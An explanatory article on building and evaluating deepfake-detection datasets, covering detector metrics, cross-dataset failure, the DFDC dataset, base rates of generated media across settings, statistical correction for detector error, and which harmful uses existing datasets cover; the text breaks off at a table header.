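# Designing datasets for deepfake detection: diversity, the rarity of generated content, and uneven coverage of harms

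## What a deepfake detector learns from and is judged on

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording that someone has made or altered with a machine-learning model so that it passes for a genuine record, usually of a real person. A deepfake detector is a program meant to distinguish deepfakes from authentic material. Instead of writing its rules by hand, developers give it thousands of labelled examples of both classes and adjust it until its answers match the labels. They then test it on examples not used in training. If the dataset is poor, the detector learns the wrong thing, and developers who test it on more of the same data get a good score and don't notice the problem.

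### How people make deepfakes

A face swap replaces one person's face with another's but keeps the footage's pose, lighting and background. *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019) describes the classic method, which uses two autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a short code and rebuild the picture from it. The autoencoders share the compressing half, but each person has a separate rebuilding half. The forger compresses a frame of person A and rebuilds it with B's half, which produces B's face with A's expression, then blends that face into the frame.

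Reenactment changes a person's performance while keeping their identity. *TriDF* (2025), a benchmark for detectors that explain their verdicts, defines it as transferring expression, head pose and gaze from one person to another. Face2Face, an early system, fitted a 3D model to each face and copied the expression settings from one to the other. Lip synchronisation is a related but narrower technique in which a model redraws mostly the mouth to match a new soundtrack.

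A fully generated image or video needs no footage of the event it shows. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main model families. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces pictures, a second tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other. A diffusion model learns how noise gradually destroys real pictures, then reverses the process to turn noise into a picture. Text-to-video systems extend diffusion to whole scenes.

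Image-editing methods start from a real photograph and change something about the person, such as age or hair. According to *DF40* (Yan, Yao and colleagues, 2024), most of these methods find the internal code from which a GAN would reproduce the photograph, then shift that code. Voices are cloned in two ways. Text-to-speech reads new words in the target's voice, and voice conversion changes the speaker in an existing recording while keeping the words.

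### From a score to an alarm

A detector gives each item a score, say between 0 and 1, with higher scores for items that look more like the generated examples in its training data. The detector that Rössler and colleagues built finds the face in a single video frame, crops the picture around it and passes the crop to a neural network. Judging a whole video also requires combining the scores of its frames. In *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset*, Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues (2019) sampled one frame per second and set two cut-offs for calling a video fake, one for the score a frame had to reach and one for how many of the frames with a visible face had to reach it.

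The score alone decides nothing. Somebody has to choose a threshold above which the system raises an alarm, and every choice trades one kind of error for another. Take an invented detector and run it on 100 generated and 100 authentic items:

| Alarm at a score of at least | Generated, alarm (true positives) | Generated, no alarm (false negatives) | Authentic, alarm (false positives) | Authentic, no alarm (true negatives) | Precision |
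|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 99 | 98% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 20 | 5 | 95 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 96 | 4 | 30 | 70 | 76% |

At a threshold of 0.7, the detector catches 80 of the 100 generated items, so its true positive rate, or recall, is 80%. It wrongly flags 5 of the 100 authentic items, a false positive rate of 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are generated, which is 80 out of 85, or 94%. Accuracy, the share of all 200 items that it classifies correctly, is 87.5%.

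Precision, unlike the two rates, depends on how many items of each class are tested. If the test had 10,000 authentic items instead of 100, the detector would still catch 80% of the generated items and flag 5% of the authentic ones. But that 5% would be 500 items instead of 5, so precision would fall from 94% to 14%.

Two other common metrics don't require choosing a threshold. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and it is about 0.94 for this detector. It equals the chance that a randomly picked generated item scores higher than a randomly picked authentic one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false positive rate equals the share of generated items missed. For this detector it is 10%, at a threshold of 0.5. Researchers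 like both metrics because they make detectors easy to compare, but users can't tell from either one where to set the threshold for new material.

### Why a good test score may not travel

Developers usually divide a dataset into three parts. They fit the detector to the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions of the detector and set its threshold, and reserve the test set for the final measurement. Rössler and colleagues split 1,000 YouTube videos, along with the forgeries made from them, using 720 of the originals for training, 140 for validation and 140 for testing. Their best network reached 99.41% accuracy on uncompressed test videos.

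They also built a second, hidden test. They collected 700 more videos, forged some of them with the same three methods, resized and compressed the results in undisclosed ways, and picked one difficult frame from each by eye. The best network reached 78.3% accuracy. Some of that drop must come from choosing hard frames, but the forging methods had not changed, and heavy compression alone had already cut the same network's accuracy on the ordinary test set to 85.49%.

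A test set from the same source as the training set shares its generators, cameras, file compression and collection habits, so any feature that happens to separate authentic from generated items in training will also separate them in the test. *Can a World Model Predict a Deepfake Video?* (Gupta, Mandloi and colleagues, 2026) lists compression traces, generator fingerprints and collection biases as common examples. Some of these features have nothing to do with forgery. If the generated files in a dataset went through one more round of compression than the authentic ones, a detector can score well through the shortcut of detecting compression alone. A generator's fingerprint is real evidence of forgery, but only for items from that generator.

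Detectors can rely on evidence of blending that only some fakes contain. Yan and colleagues note that most well-known face-swap datasets contain fakes made by pasting a new face into an old background, and some of the best detectors look for the seam. Newer swapping tools such as SimSwap generate the whole image, including the background, so they leave no seam. Yan and colleagues also trained a standard network, Xception, on face swaps made from FaceForensics++ videos. Its AUC was 0.991 on swaps from that source, 0.892 on reenactments and 0.810 on fully generated faces. When the test footage also came from a different source, the AUCs fell to 0.922, 0.657 and 0.642, respectively.

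A detector's errors may fall unevenly on authentic and fake media. In *Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints* (2026), a detector still recognised authentic video across datasets but was consistently poor at detecting fakes from unfamiliar generators. Rössler and colleagues changed the file handling rather than the generators, and found that performance fell most on authentic images. One plausible explanation is that unusual compression makes authentic material look suspicious, whereas a new generator does not leave the traces the detector has learned to look for.

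The usual remedy is cross-dataset evaluation, training on one dataset and testing on another, but this test is only as hard as the second dataset. Gupta and colleagues give results for five detectors, including their own, all trained only on FaceForensics++. On Celeb-DF v2, another face-swap collection from the same period, their AUCs were between 0.905 and 0.957. On *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), a collection of deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024, the AUCs were between 0.571 and 0.664, the lowest of which is not far above guessing. For this reason, *Deepfake Detection Generalization with Diffusion Noise* (2026) proposes a stricter version, cross-model evaluation, in which none of the generators behind the test items contributed to the training data.

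### One dataset from the inside

The DeepFake Detection Challenge dataset is worth examining closely because its makers recorded many of their decisions. According to Meta AI, Facebook launched the challenge in September 2019 with Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and academics from several universities, and offered $1 million in prizes. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes the data.

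Earlier collections had mostly taken their videos from YouTube without asking the people in them. Facebook instead paid 3,426 actors, who each agreed to appear in a machine-learning dataset and to have their face manipulated. They recorded 48,190 videos, averaging just over a minute, indoors and outdoors and without professional lighting or make-up. The team wanted the kind of footage that someone might use to make a deepfake of a private person.

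Computing time limited how many pairs of people could be swapped, because the main swapping method needs a separate model for each pair and each model takes about a day to train on one graphics processor. Training a model for every pair in an initial group of 857 actors would have meant more than 360,000 models and almost 1,000 years of processor time. The team instead paired people of similar appearance, which also gave better swaps, and trained 6,683 models. Of the full group of actors, only 960 ended up in the dataset.

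Most of the fakes were made with the autoencoder method, because most public deepfakes at the time were too. The team added a cruder technique that warps one face onto the landmarks of another, and three methods based on GANs: Neural Talking Heads, FSGAN and StyleGAN. Some videos got a sharpening filter, which made them noticeably more convincing. Some clips also got a cloned voice, whether or not the face was fake. The competition did not count a cloned voice as a deepfake, so a clip with an authentic face and a synthetic voice was labeled "authentic". That rule was reasonable for a contest about faces, but the labels would mislead anyone who reused them to train an audio detector.

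The finished training set held 119,154 ten-second clips of 486 people, and 83.9% of the clips were fakes. The public test set, used to rank entrants during the competition, had 4,000 clips of 214 other people. The private test set, used to decide the prizes, had 10,000 clips, half showing another 260 people and half taken from the internet. Half the clips in each test set were fakes. No actor appeared in more than one of the three sets, so a detector could not improve its score by memorizing a face and its label.

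The test clips also differed from the training clips in other ways. The team altered about 79% of the clips they had filmed for the tests, using blur, noise, lower resolution, overlaid text or, in the private set, dog-face and flower-crown social media filters. They put the logos of YouTube deepfake channels only on authentic videos, to catch any detector that had learned to treat the logo as proof of a fake. The filmed half of the private test included new people and new processing, but no generation method that was missing from the training set. New generators appeared only in the internet half, where the best entries did clearly worse.

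Fakes made up 83.9% of the training set and 50% of the tests, but neither ratio was meant to match real traffic, where Dolhansky and colleagues put the share of fakes at perhaps less than one in a million. The training share is high mostly because one filmed video can serve as the basis for many swaps, which made fakes easy to produce. The even split in the tests makes scores easy to read.

### A short history of public datasets, 2018 to 2024

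Most of the generators used in the early deepfake datasets are now obsolete. The first public collections were tiny. According to the survey in *DF40*, UADFV held 49 generated videos and DF-TIMIT held 640. FaceForensics++ followed in 2019, and *DBCF* (2026) describes its final form as 1,000 authentic videos paired with 4,000 manipulated ones from four methods. Celeb-DF added 5,639 swaps in 2020, all made with a single method and featuring only 59 people. The DeepFake Detection Challenge passed 100,000 swaps the same year.

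After that the number of methods grew faster than the number of videos. ForgeryNet (2021) used 15 methods. By 2023 researchers were also assembling sets of faces from diffusion models, and the ASVspoof series covered speech separately. *DF40*, in 2024, covered 40 methods: 10 for swapping faces, 13 for reenactment, 12 for generating whole faces and 5 for editing them. Yan and colleagues took most of its real footage from two older datasets, FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF, partly to make their results comparable with earlier work.

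Researchers still train detectors on old datasets. The detectors in *DBCF* and in the paper by Gupta and colleagues, both from autumn 2026, were trained on FaceForensics++, which was then seven years old. *DF26* (2026), a benchmark of public-speaking videos from current text-to-video and image-to-video generators, describes the output of these systems as drastically different from the face-swap material in the older sets. It also reports that detectors with strong results on FaceForensics++ and the DeepFake Detection Challenge often fail on generators they were not trained on.

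### What the Partnership on AI advised

Some of this was foreseeable in 2020. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, media organisations and civil-society groups, helped govern the challenge through a steering committee that included members from the BBC, Facebook, Microsoft, The New York Times and the human-rights group WITNESS. Partnership on AI's *On AI & Media Integrity* records that the committee was already asking during that work how one might "eventually" build a video dataset with a realistic distribution of harmful deepfakes, which implies that the challenge's own dataset did not have one.

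The committee's report came out in March 2020. Leibowicz (2020), in *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge*, introduced it with the argument that detection tools must rest on the real-world dynamics of synthetic media. The advice on data, in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), makes three demands. A dataset should be diverse, in recording environment and in other respects. It should resemble the content that people come across in the world. And the design should take account of how much rarer generated content is than authentic content. (The summary adds, without giving evidence, that most datasets of the time were aimed at pornographic material.)

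It is hard to meet all three at once, because diversity requires including unusual generators, faces and conditions more often than they occur, while resemblance requires matching their actual frequency. Dolhansky and colleagues compromised by making most of their fakes with the most common method and the rest with several rarer ones. They saw no practical way to match the rarity of deepfakes. At one deepfake per million videos, a test set with 100 deepfakes would need 100 million authentic videos, so they kept the even split and proposed to correct for it in the scoring.

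## Specifying the setting the data must stand for

The Partnership on AI asked for datasets that resemble the content people come across in the world, but a platform moderator, a fact-checker and a bank's fraud team come across very different content. Each could carefully collect 10,000 items, and the three datasets would still have little in common. The word "representative" means nothing until the designer names a population, the full set of items that the sample is supposed to stand for. That might be every video uploaded to one platform in one month, or every call to one bank's helpline.

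### Five settings

The settings below differ in what the detector receives, who selected it, and the base rate, which is the share of received items that are generated.

| Setting | What arrives | Who selected it | Likely base rate | Cost of a missed fake | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning all uploads to a platform | Everything users post, from holiday clips to adverts and memes | Nobody except the users who posted it | Unknown. Anything from under 0.1% to several per cent, depending on platform, format and definition | A deceptive post spreads until someone reports it | A genuine post gets a wrong label, loses reach or disappears |
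| Fact-checking desk | Images and videos attached to a disputed claim | Readers and staff who already had doubts | 10–20%, measured on a similar stream | The desk vouches for a forgery | The desk calls genuine evidence fake |
| Bank call centre | Live speech over a phone line | Callers. Fraudsters choose which accounts to attack | Unmeasured. One published scenario uses 0.1%, another 9% | A fraudster gets into an account | A customer faces extra questions or can't reach their money |
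| Remote identity check | A photo of an identity document and a selfie or short video | Applicants. Attackers choose when and how often to try | Unmeasured. Probably low on most days, with bursts | Someone opens an account under a false identity | An honest applicant has to wait or gets turned away |
| Complaints about intimate images | Sexual images and videos, or links to them | The person shown, or someone acting for them | Unmeasured. Perhaps most items on a form for deepfakes, far fewer on a form for any intimate image shared without consent | Staff treat a fabricated image as a record of something that happened | Staff dismiss a recording of real abuse as fake |

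Only the fact-checking rate rests on a measurement. The others are judgements, and a designer with access to the real stream should replace them.

The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on what the alarm triggers. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, examined how four large platforms label generated content. YouTube lets creators remove a label that its internal detection system has applied, so an honest creator whose video is wrongly labelled loses a little time. Instagram's reports to an EU database cover harsher measures. Instagram had removed or demoted 99.97% of the content that those reports tagged as synthetic media between January 2025 and September 2026. Users whose content is wrongly removed or demoted can lose their audience.

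### Why fact-checkers see more fakes than platforms do

In an invented example, 1 in 1,000 uploads to a platform is generated, and users report 2% of the generated items but only 0.01% of the authentic ones. Ten million uploads then include 10,000 generated items, of which users report 200, and 9,990,000 authentic items, of which they report 999. Reviewers who read the reports see 200 fakes among 1,199 items, or almost 17%, although only 0.1% of all uploads are generated. The ratio of generated to authentic items is 200 times higher among reported items than among all uploads because users report generated items at 200 times the rate of authentic ones.

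Volunteers on X write Community Notes on posts they consider misleading. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected the notes about images and videos up to January 2026. They sorted the entries with keywords and a vision-language model, and found that generated content accounted for 16.3% of 66,135 image entries and 12.8% of 86,131 video entries. They then checked 600 entries by hand, and the hand labels agreed with the automatic ones for 91% of the images and 87% of the videos marked as AI-generated. The shares of generated content are averages over several years in which it was rising, so the current shares are probably higher.

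Most of the other entries were authentic footage with a false caption (60.2% of the images and 75.6% of the videos). A detector at a fact-checking desk therefore mostly processes authentic material that is misleading anyway, and a result of "not generated" does not mean that a post is true. The selection also favours fakes that somebody recognised, because a fake that nobody doubts never gets a note. Generated images received their first note after a median of 11.7 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for miscaptioned ones.

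Dolhansky and colleagues drew the same distinction in 2020. In one use, experts have already singled out a video and want the detector's score as additional evidence. In the other, someone searches a huge collection for the few fakes in it. Their figure of less than one in a million referred to the second use.

### Guesses and measurements

That figure was a guess, and a recent one is much higher. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). The two guesses differ by a factor of 500,000, but Dolhansky and colleagues meant face-swapped videos among all videos, while Farid meant fake content among the things that many people see.

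The supply of generated video has grown since 2020. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) added up the output that six video-generation services disclose and got about 6.2 billion videos a year, 3.8 billion of them from Grok Imagine. This total isn't a base rate, because nobody knows how many of those videos people post, and many wouldn't pass for genuine footage. But if people posted just 1% of them, the 2020 guess of one in a million would require 62 trillion authentic uploads a year, more than 7,000 for every person alive. That guess can't be right for generated video in general, though it may have been reasonable for face swaps.

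The usual historical figure for images comes from *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2024). Between 7 and 15 March 2023, they downloaded the profile pictures of accounts that appeared in a random 1% sample of public tweets. Their detector flagged 7,723 of 14,989,385 pictures (0.052%) as AI-generated.

That percentage is easy to misuse. Ricker and colleagues built the detector for faces from StyleGAN2, the GAN behind the website thispersondoesnotexist.com, so their count largely leaves out other generators. The denominator also includes logos, animals and faces too small to analyse. A filter discarded 57% of the pictures for such reasons, and 0.12% of the rest were flagged. The percentage also depends on when the sample was taken. About a fifth of the flagged accounts belonged to what looks like a single spam network, and nearly all of those dated from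 five days in February 2023, so a sample from January would have missed them.

Two later studies of political images found far higher shares. *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check about 2.5 million images from posts that matched keywords about the US presidential election, from July to September 2024. Of the images that received a usable answer, 12.33% were classified as AI-generated. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) used the newer GPT-5.4-mini to check 104,562 images from US candidates' websites and X accounts, from 2023 to 2025, and 6.1% were flagged. Both figures are raw detector output and cover any generated image, including obvious cartoons.

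**Video and mixed feeds.** The newest measurement is from late August 2026. Rijsbosch and colleagues opened fresh accounts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, searched for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and judged a random subset of the posts by hand. Of 400 posts from these searches, 43 were deepfakes, or 11%, with a sampling error of about plus or minus three percentage points. The researchers used the EU's definition, which also covers realistic footage of places and events that could plausibly exist, so a deepfake in this count need not show a real person.

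Rijsbosch and colleagues consider 11% a lower bound, since they counted an item only if they saw clear signs of generation. They also warn against reading it as a rate for whole platforms. They cite a June 2025 audit in which the non-profit AI Forensics found generated content in roughly 25% of top search results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. AI Forensics counted all generated content and used different searches, so the 11% found a year later doesn't indicate a decline.

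Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* gives an estimate closer to what people actually watch. In October 2025, the organisation and its partners drew random samples of posts on public-interest topics in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia, giving more weight to posts that more people had seen. Professional fact-checkers found that 25% of the TikTok posts were misleading, and that 24% of those contained generated images or video. Multiplying the two shares puts misleading posts with generated images or video at about 6% of the TikTok sample. The same calculation gives roughly 2% for YouTube, 1% for Facebook, 0.5% for X and 0.2% for Instagram, and the LinkedIn sample contained none.

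These products leave out generated posts that weren't misleading, but weighting by views probably makes the products higher than the generated share of uploads. Chrysidis and colleagues found that, among posts with Community Notes, generated images were on average 1.56 times as common in the most viral 1% as in the whole set.

**Audio and calls.** Nobody seems to have published a measured rate for cloned voices on the phone. In *SoK*, Layton, Tucker and colleagues consider a call centre that receives about 4,400 calls a month. It would get about 4 fake calls a month in a scenario where 1 call in 1,074 is a deepfake, and about 400 in a scenario where 1 in 11 is. A bank with no data of its own could reasonably plan for both, since a detector that is tolerable at the higher rate may overwhelm its staff with false alarms at the lower one.

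Robocall counts don't show how many calls use generated speech. *Robocalls* (2026) puts the total for December 2025 at 4.1 billion, but the US regulator's definition covers any call made with an automatic dialler or with a recorded or artificial voice, so a pharmacy's recorded reminder counts the same as a scam call that uses a relative's cloned voice to ask for money.

### Correcting a share that came from a detector

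Only a detector can affordably count the fakes among millions of items. But when fakes are rare, false alarms can make up most of what it flags.

The correction takes two lines of algebra. Let *p* be the true rate of generated items, *t* the detector's true positive rate, *f* its false positive rate and *q* the share of all items that it flags. Generated items contribute *t* × *p* to the flagged share, and authentic items contribute *f* × (1 − *p*):

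*q* = *t* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*) = *f* + (*t* − *f*) × *p*

Solving for *p* gives:

**true rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)**

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct disease surveys for imperfect tests.

Suppose a detector flags 0.2% of a stream, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The estimated share of generated items is (0.2 − 0.1) / (90 − 0.1), or about 0.11%. In a million items, about 1,110 would be generated, and about 1,000 of the detector's 2,000 alarms would be false. But if the false positive rate is actually 0.2%, the estimate falls to zero, because the detector would raise 2,000 alarms on a stream with no generated items.

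So the whole result depends on a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in the false positive rate, which a small test can't resolve. With 1,000 authentic test items, the expected number of false alarms is one at the lower rate and two at the higher. Measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 points takes roughly 96,000 authentic items. Errors in the true positive rate change the estimate less. If the detector catches 60% of the fakes instead of 90%, the estimate rises from 0.11% to 0.17%.

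Both rates must also hold for the stream in question, and the campaign study is an example of what happens when they don't. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested their detector on 340 images from the earlier study of X, half of them generated. Authentic images that it wrongly flagged made up 5.2% of the whole test. Since only half the images were authentic, the false positive rate was about 10%. The detector flagged only 6.1% of the campaign material, so the formula gives a negative prevalence. The likeliest explanation is that authentic campaign images trigger the detector less often than the authentic test images did. Nobody has measured how much less often, so the 6.1% can't be turned into a base rate. Comparisons between years or candidates may still hold if the detector's errors stay the same across them.

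The 12.33% share from the 2024 election also shrinks when corrected for detector error. Gueorguieva and colleagues quote a false positive rate of 6.5% and a false negative rate of 1.6% for that study's detector. If these are rates within each class, the corrected share is about 6.3%, half the published one. Chen and colleagues also ran their own validation test, but its authentic images came from a general collection of web pictures, which may contain fewer of the memes and graphics common in political posts.

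For video, the correction is currently almost useless. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos that included output from current generators and files re-encoded by different platforms. At a false positive rate of 1%, none caught more than 15% of the fakes. A detector that caught 15% would flag 1% of a stream with no fakes and 1.14% of a stream where one video in a hundred is fake. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate would shift the estimated share of fakes by about 0.7 points.

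### Measuring a rare thing anyway

A detector can still measure how common something rare is if its false alarms are even rarer and someone checks them on the stream itself. Ricker and colleagues ran their detector on a random tenth of the profile pictures and labelled the 1,000 highest-scoring faces by hand. They used half of the clear cases to set the threshold and half to estimate errors. The detector missed about 3% of the generated faces, and 1.4% of the faces it flagged were authentic. That implies roughly 108 false alarms in 15 million pictures, or 7 per million. Correcting for both errors leaves the 0.052% estimate almost unchanged.

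Their labelling relied on two peculiarities of StyleGAN2: it places faces in nearly the same position every time, and it can rebuild its own pictures more closely than it can rebuild photographs. An annotator using these clues labelled 99 of 100 trial images correctly. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people without such clues averaged 54% accuracy on pictures from a deliberately difficult set of 120. Hand labels for pictures from current generators therefore need evidence beyond the picture's appearance, such as an earlier copy or a statement from whoever made it.

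Material that predates generative models offers another check on false alarms. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used this check for text, with more than five million web pages archived between 2019 and 2026. Language models wrote very little of the text on pages from before 2022, so nearly every flag on those pages had to be a mistake. The researchers used these mistakes to estimate false positive rates by language, type of site and length of text, and they used labelled benchmarks to estimate how much the detectors missed. In the early years, the share the detectors flagged was well above the estimate corrected for these errors. A platform could similarly run an image or video detector on uploads that predate generative models. The resulting false positive rate would only be a starting point, because cameras and compression have changed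 since then. Visokay and colleagues also allowed their error rates to change after the pre-2022 control period.

Labelling a random sample without any detector avoids the formula, but it works only for fairly common content. The 400 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues checked were enough to measure a rate near 11%. At a rate of 0.1%, the same sample would most likely contain no fakes, and finding 100 would require labelling about 100,000 posts.

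### A specification to fill in

The designer should write the specification, including a definition of the generated class, before collecting any data. Rijsbosch and colleagues annotated 500 posts, including 100 from searches for AI-related words. Of the 500, 177 were generated or manipulated but only 75 were deepfakes, so the broader definition more than doubles the rate.

The example entries below describe an imaginary fact-checking desk in Spain.

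| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The stream, who selects from it, and what the dataset leaves out | Every image or video that readers send to the tip line or staff pick for checking, without duplicates |
| Period | First and last date of arrival, and when to renew the data | 1 July to 31 December 2026, renewed every six months |
| Media types | Formats, typical length and the processing that files have been through | Photos and videos under three minutes, with sound, mostly forwarded through messaging apps |
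| Languages | Languages of speech and visible text, with rough shares | Spanish 80%, Catalan 10%, others 10% |
| Generated class | What counts, including partial edits | Any face, voice or scene that a model made or replaced. Colour correction and upscaling don't count |
| Range of base rates | A low and a high value, with the evidence for each | 10% to 30%. The low end is a little below the Community Notes figures and the high end is a guess, to be replaced once staff have checked 500 items |
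| Harm categories | Uses the data must contain, and uses it doesn't cover | Political deception, false medical advice and investment fraud. Intimate images go to another service |
| Error costs | What an alarm sets off, and how many false alarms one caught fake is worth | An alarm sends the item to a specialist for an hour. A miss may end in a published error. Up to 20 false alarms per fake caught |

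The base rate needs to be specified as a range because it changes, sometimes within weeks, as it did with the spam network on Twitter. A detector intended for two settings, such as a tip line and a full upload stream, needs a separate specification and test set for each, because an average of the two would not describe either setting.

The same form works for judging an existing dataset. For the DeepFake Detection Challenge training set, the population would be ten-second clips of paid actors, most with swapped faces, and the entry for harm categories would be empty.

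## Which harmful uses deepfakes serve, and which of them datasets contain

People often claim that most detection datasets concentrate on pornographic deepfakes. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute made an early version of this claim in its summary of the Partnership on AI's report, published on 24 March 2020, which said that most datasets in the field "aim to mitigate the spread of pornographic material". The institute named no dataset and gave no count. Leibowicz did not mention pornography when announcing the report on 12 March. Neither did the Partnership in its earlier post about the challenge, where it referred to deepfakes made "to sow discord or cause harm". The sentence about pornography is the institute's paraphrase, so it would be wrong to quote it as the Partnership's own words.

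The institute also wrote about the purpose of datasets, while the common claim is about their contents. A team worried about pornography could still build its dataset from television interviews. Even if most deepfakes in circulation were pornographic, most of those in datasets might not be.

### What people use deepfakes for

The best-known figure on how deepfakes are used comes from *The State of Deepfakes*, a 2019 report by Deeptrace, a company that sold detection software. About 96% of the deepfake videos Deeptrace found online were pornographic, most of them on websites dedicated to such material. The count covers videos in circulation, not training data, and predates the image generators that now produce much of this material.

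*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied models shared online for making pictures of a particular person. Most are small add-on files that adapt an open image generator such as Stable Diffusion. Training one takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. The researchers found almost 35,000 of these models, mostly on the sharing site Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of the roughly 2,000 examined in detail, 96% depicted women, a newer figure that is easy to confuse with the earlier 96%.

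Many of the models had tags or descriptions that pointed to sexual use, although the sites' rules forbid it. But Hawkins and colleagues only counted the models and didn't run any of them. One model can produce any number of images, so their figures don't measure what share of the output is sexual.

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied the Adult Requests board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where people ask for sexual deepfakes. They collected 49,874 images and videos from threads archived between 27 January and 8 March 2026. Automatic filters picked out 15,902 generated sexual images. The researchers also counted all 8,203 usable videos, because over 98% of a random sample of 200 were generated sexual content. The total was 24,105 items, or 48% of the files. The rest included memes and the ordinary photographs that users post with their requests.

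People who were not celebrities appeared in 55.8% of the items, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Cui and colleagues interpret the difference as a shift towards ordinary people, which is plausible now that the tools need so few photographs. However, much of the earlier research covered MrDeepFakes, a forum that allowed only celebrity targets, so some of the rise must come from studying different sources. The new figure is also approximate, because the classifier that separated celebrities from everyone else was right on 88 of 100 test images.

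*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) sampled about 2 million public conversations with Grok, the chatbot built into X, between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok produced an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could analyse 50,041. A vision-language model flagged 2,643 as sexualised images of real people made without consent. Human annotation lowered the estimate to about 1,500, which is 3% of the image conversations and about 0.07% of all the conversations.

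About 42% of the requests involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, and 54% involved changing the person into a sexualised outfit (a request could involve both). A dataset limited to nude images would therefore miss part of this abuse. Content creators, celebrities and private individuals each made up about a quarter of the targets.

These places also differ in volume. The 4chan items average about 590 a day. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or more than 270,000 a day. The estimate dates from the weeks after Grok gained image editing in December 2025. "Sexualised" is a looser category than the explicit material on 4chan, but the difference in definition is unlikely to explain a more than 400-fold gap. Any overall percentage would depend heavily on whether the researcher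 included Grok, and in which weeks.

**Images of children.** Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, cites figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that runs a hotline for reporting child sexual abuse material. The foundation assessed 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. These numbers depend on what reaches the hotline, and Raza notes that little of what circulates in encrypted chats does. Counts of victims are also uncertain. Raza writes of thousands of victims in South Korea's 2024 school deepfake crisis, but the headline of a news report he cites for this gives the education ministry's count for that year as 799 students and 31 teachers.

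**Fraud.** Researchers searching public media can find scam advertisements that use a faked celebrity, but not scam calls, which are private. Evidence of these calls comes mostly from complaints and individual cases. In the most widely reported case, a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic. Raza reports that complaints to the FBI involving synthetic media have grown more than tenfold since the bureau began flagging them in 2022. But many victims never complain, and earlier FBI totals did not separate cloned-voice fraud from ordinary business email scams. These sources therefore don't provide a count of fraudulent deepfakes to compare with the counts of sexual ones.

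**Political deception.** *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) draws on the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which collects mostly American cases from social media, from 2018 onwards. The database includes only politically relevant incidents, so the paper can't show how common political deepfakes are compared with other kinds.

Raza argues that researchers spent years preparing for a political catastrophe that never happened. There is no documented case of a deepfake video deciding the 2024 national elections in the United States, India, Indonesia or the United Kingdom, or that year's European Union election. This argument is about the effect of political deepfakes rather than their number, and Raza names several that circulated, including a video that recreated Indonesia's dead dictator Suharto and a robocall in New Hampshire that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice.

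| Who counted | Where and when | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeptrace | Online video, mostly on pornography sites, 2019 | Deepfake videos | About 96% pornographic |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Civitai and Hugging Face, up to early 2025 | Downloadable models of particular people | Almost 35,000, many with signs of sexual intent |
| Cui and colleagues | 4chan's Adult Requests board, January to March 2026 | All images and videos | 48% generated sexual content |
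| Fontana and colleagues | Grok's public replies on X, February to March 2026 | Conversations in which Grok made an image | About 3% sexualised a real person |
| *Fit for Purpose?* | Social media, mostly American, from 2018 | Political incidents | All political, by design |

By contrast, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* that over 95% of the deepfake videos Meta detected in 2023 served fraud or political manipulation. They cite "Yan et al. 2024", which is also their label for *DF40*. But *DF40* is a benchmark of forgery methods, built largely from older research footage, and does not study Meta's moderation. Its introduction warns of digital crime and damage to social trust but cites no figure from Meta. The 95% figure is unusable until someone produces the original count. Even if genuine, it would describe only Meta's own platforms,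 which ban pornography.

A designer therefore has to count the mix of harms, like the base rate, in the stream that the specification names.

### What the datasets contain

None of the widely used datasets below is mostly pornographic, and those that researchers made in the laboratory contain almost no pornography. The less familiar datasets in the list are WildDeepfake, a 2020 collection of faces cut from 707 deepfake videos found online, and DeepFake-MIX, which Yang and colleagues published with their study.

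| Dataset | Source footage | People shown | Harm category |
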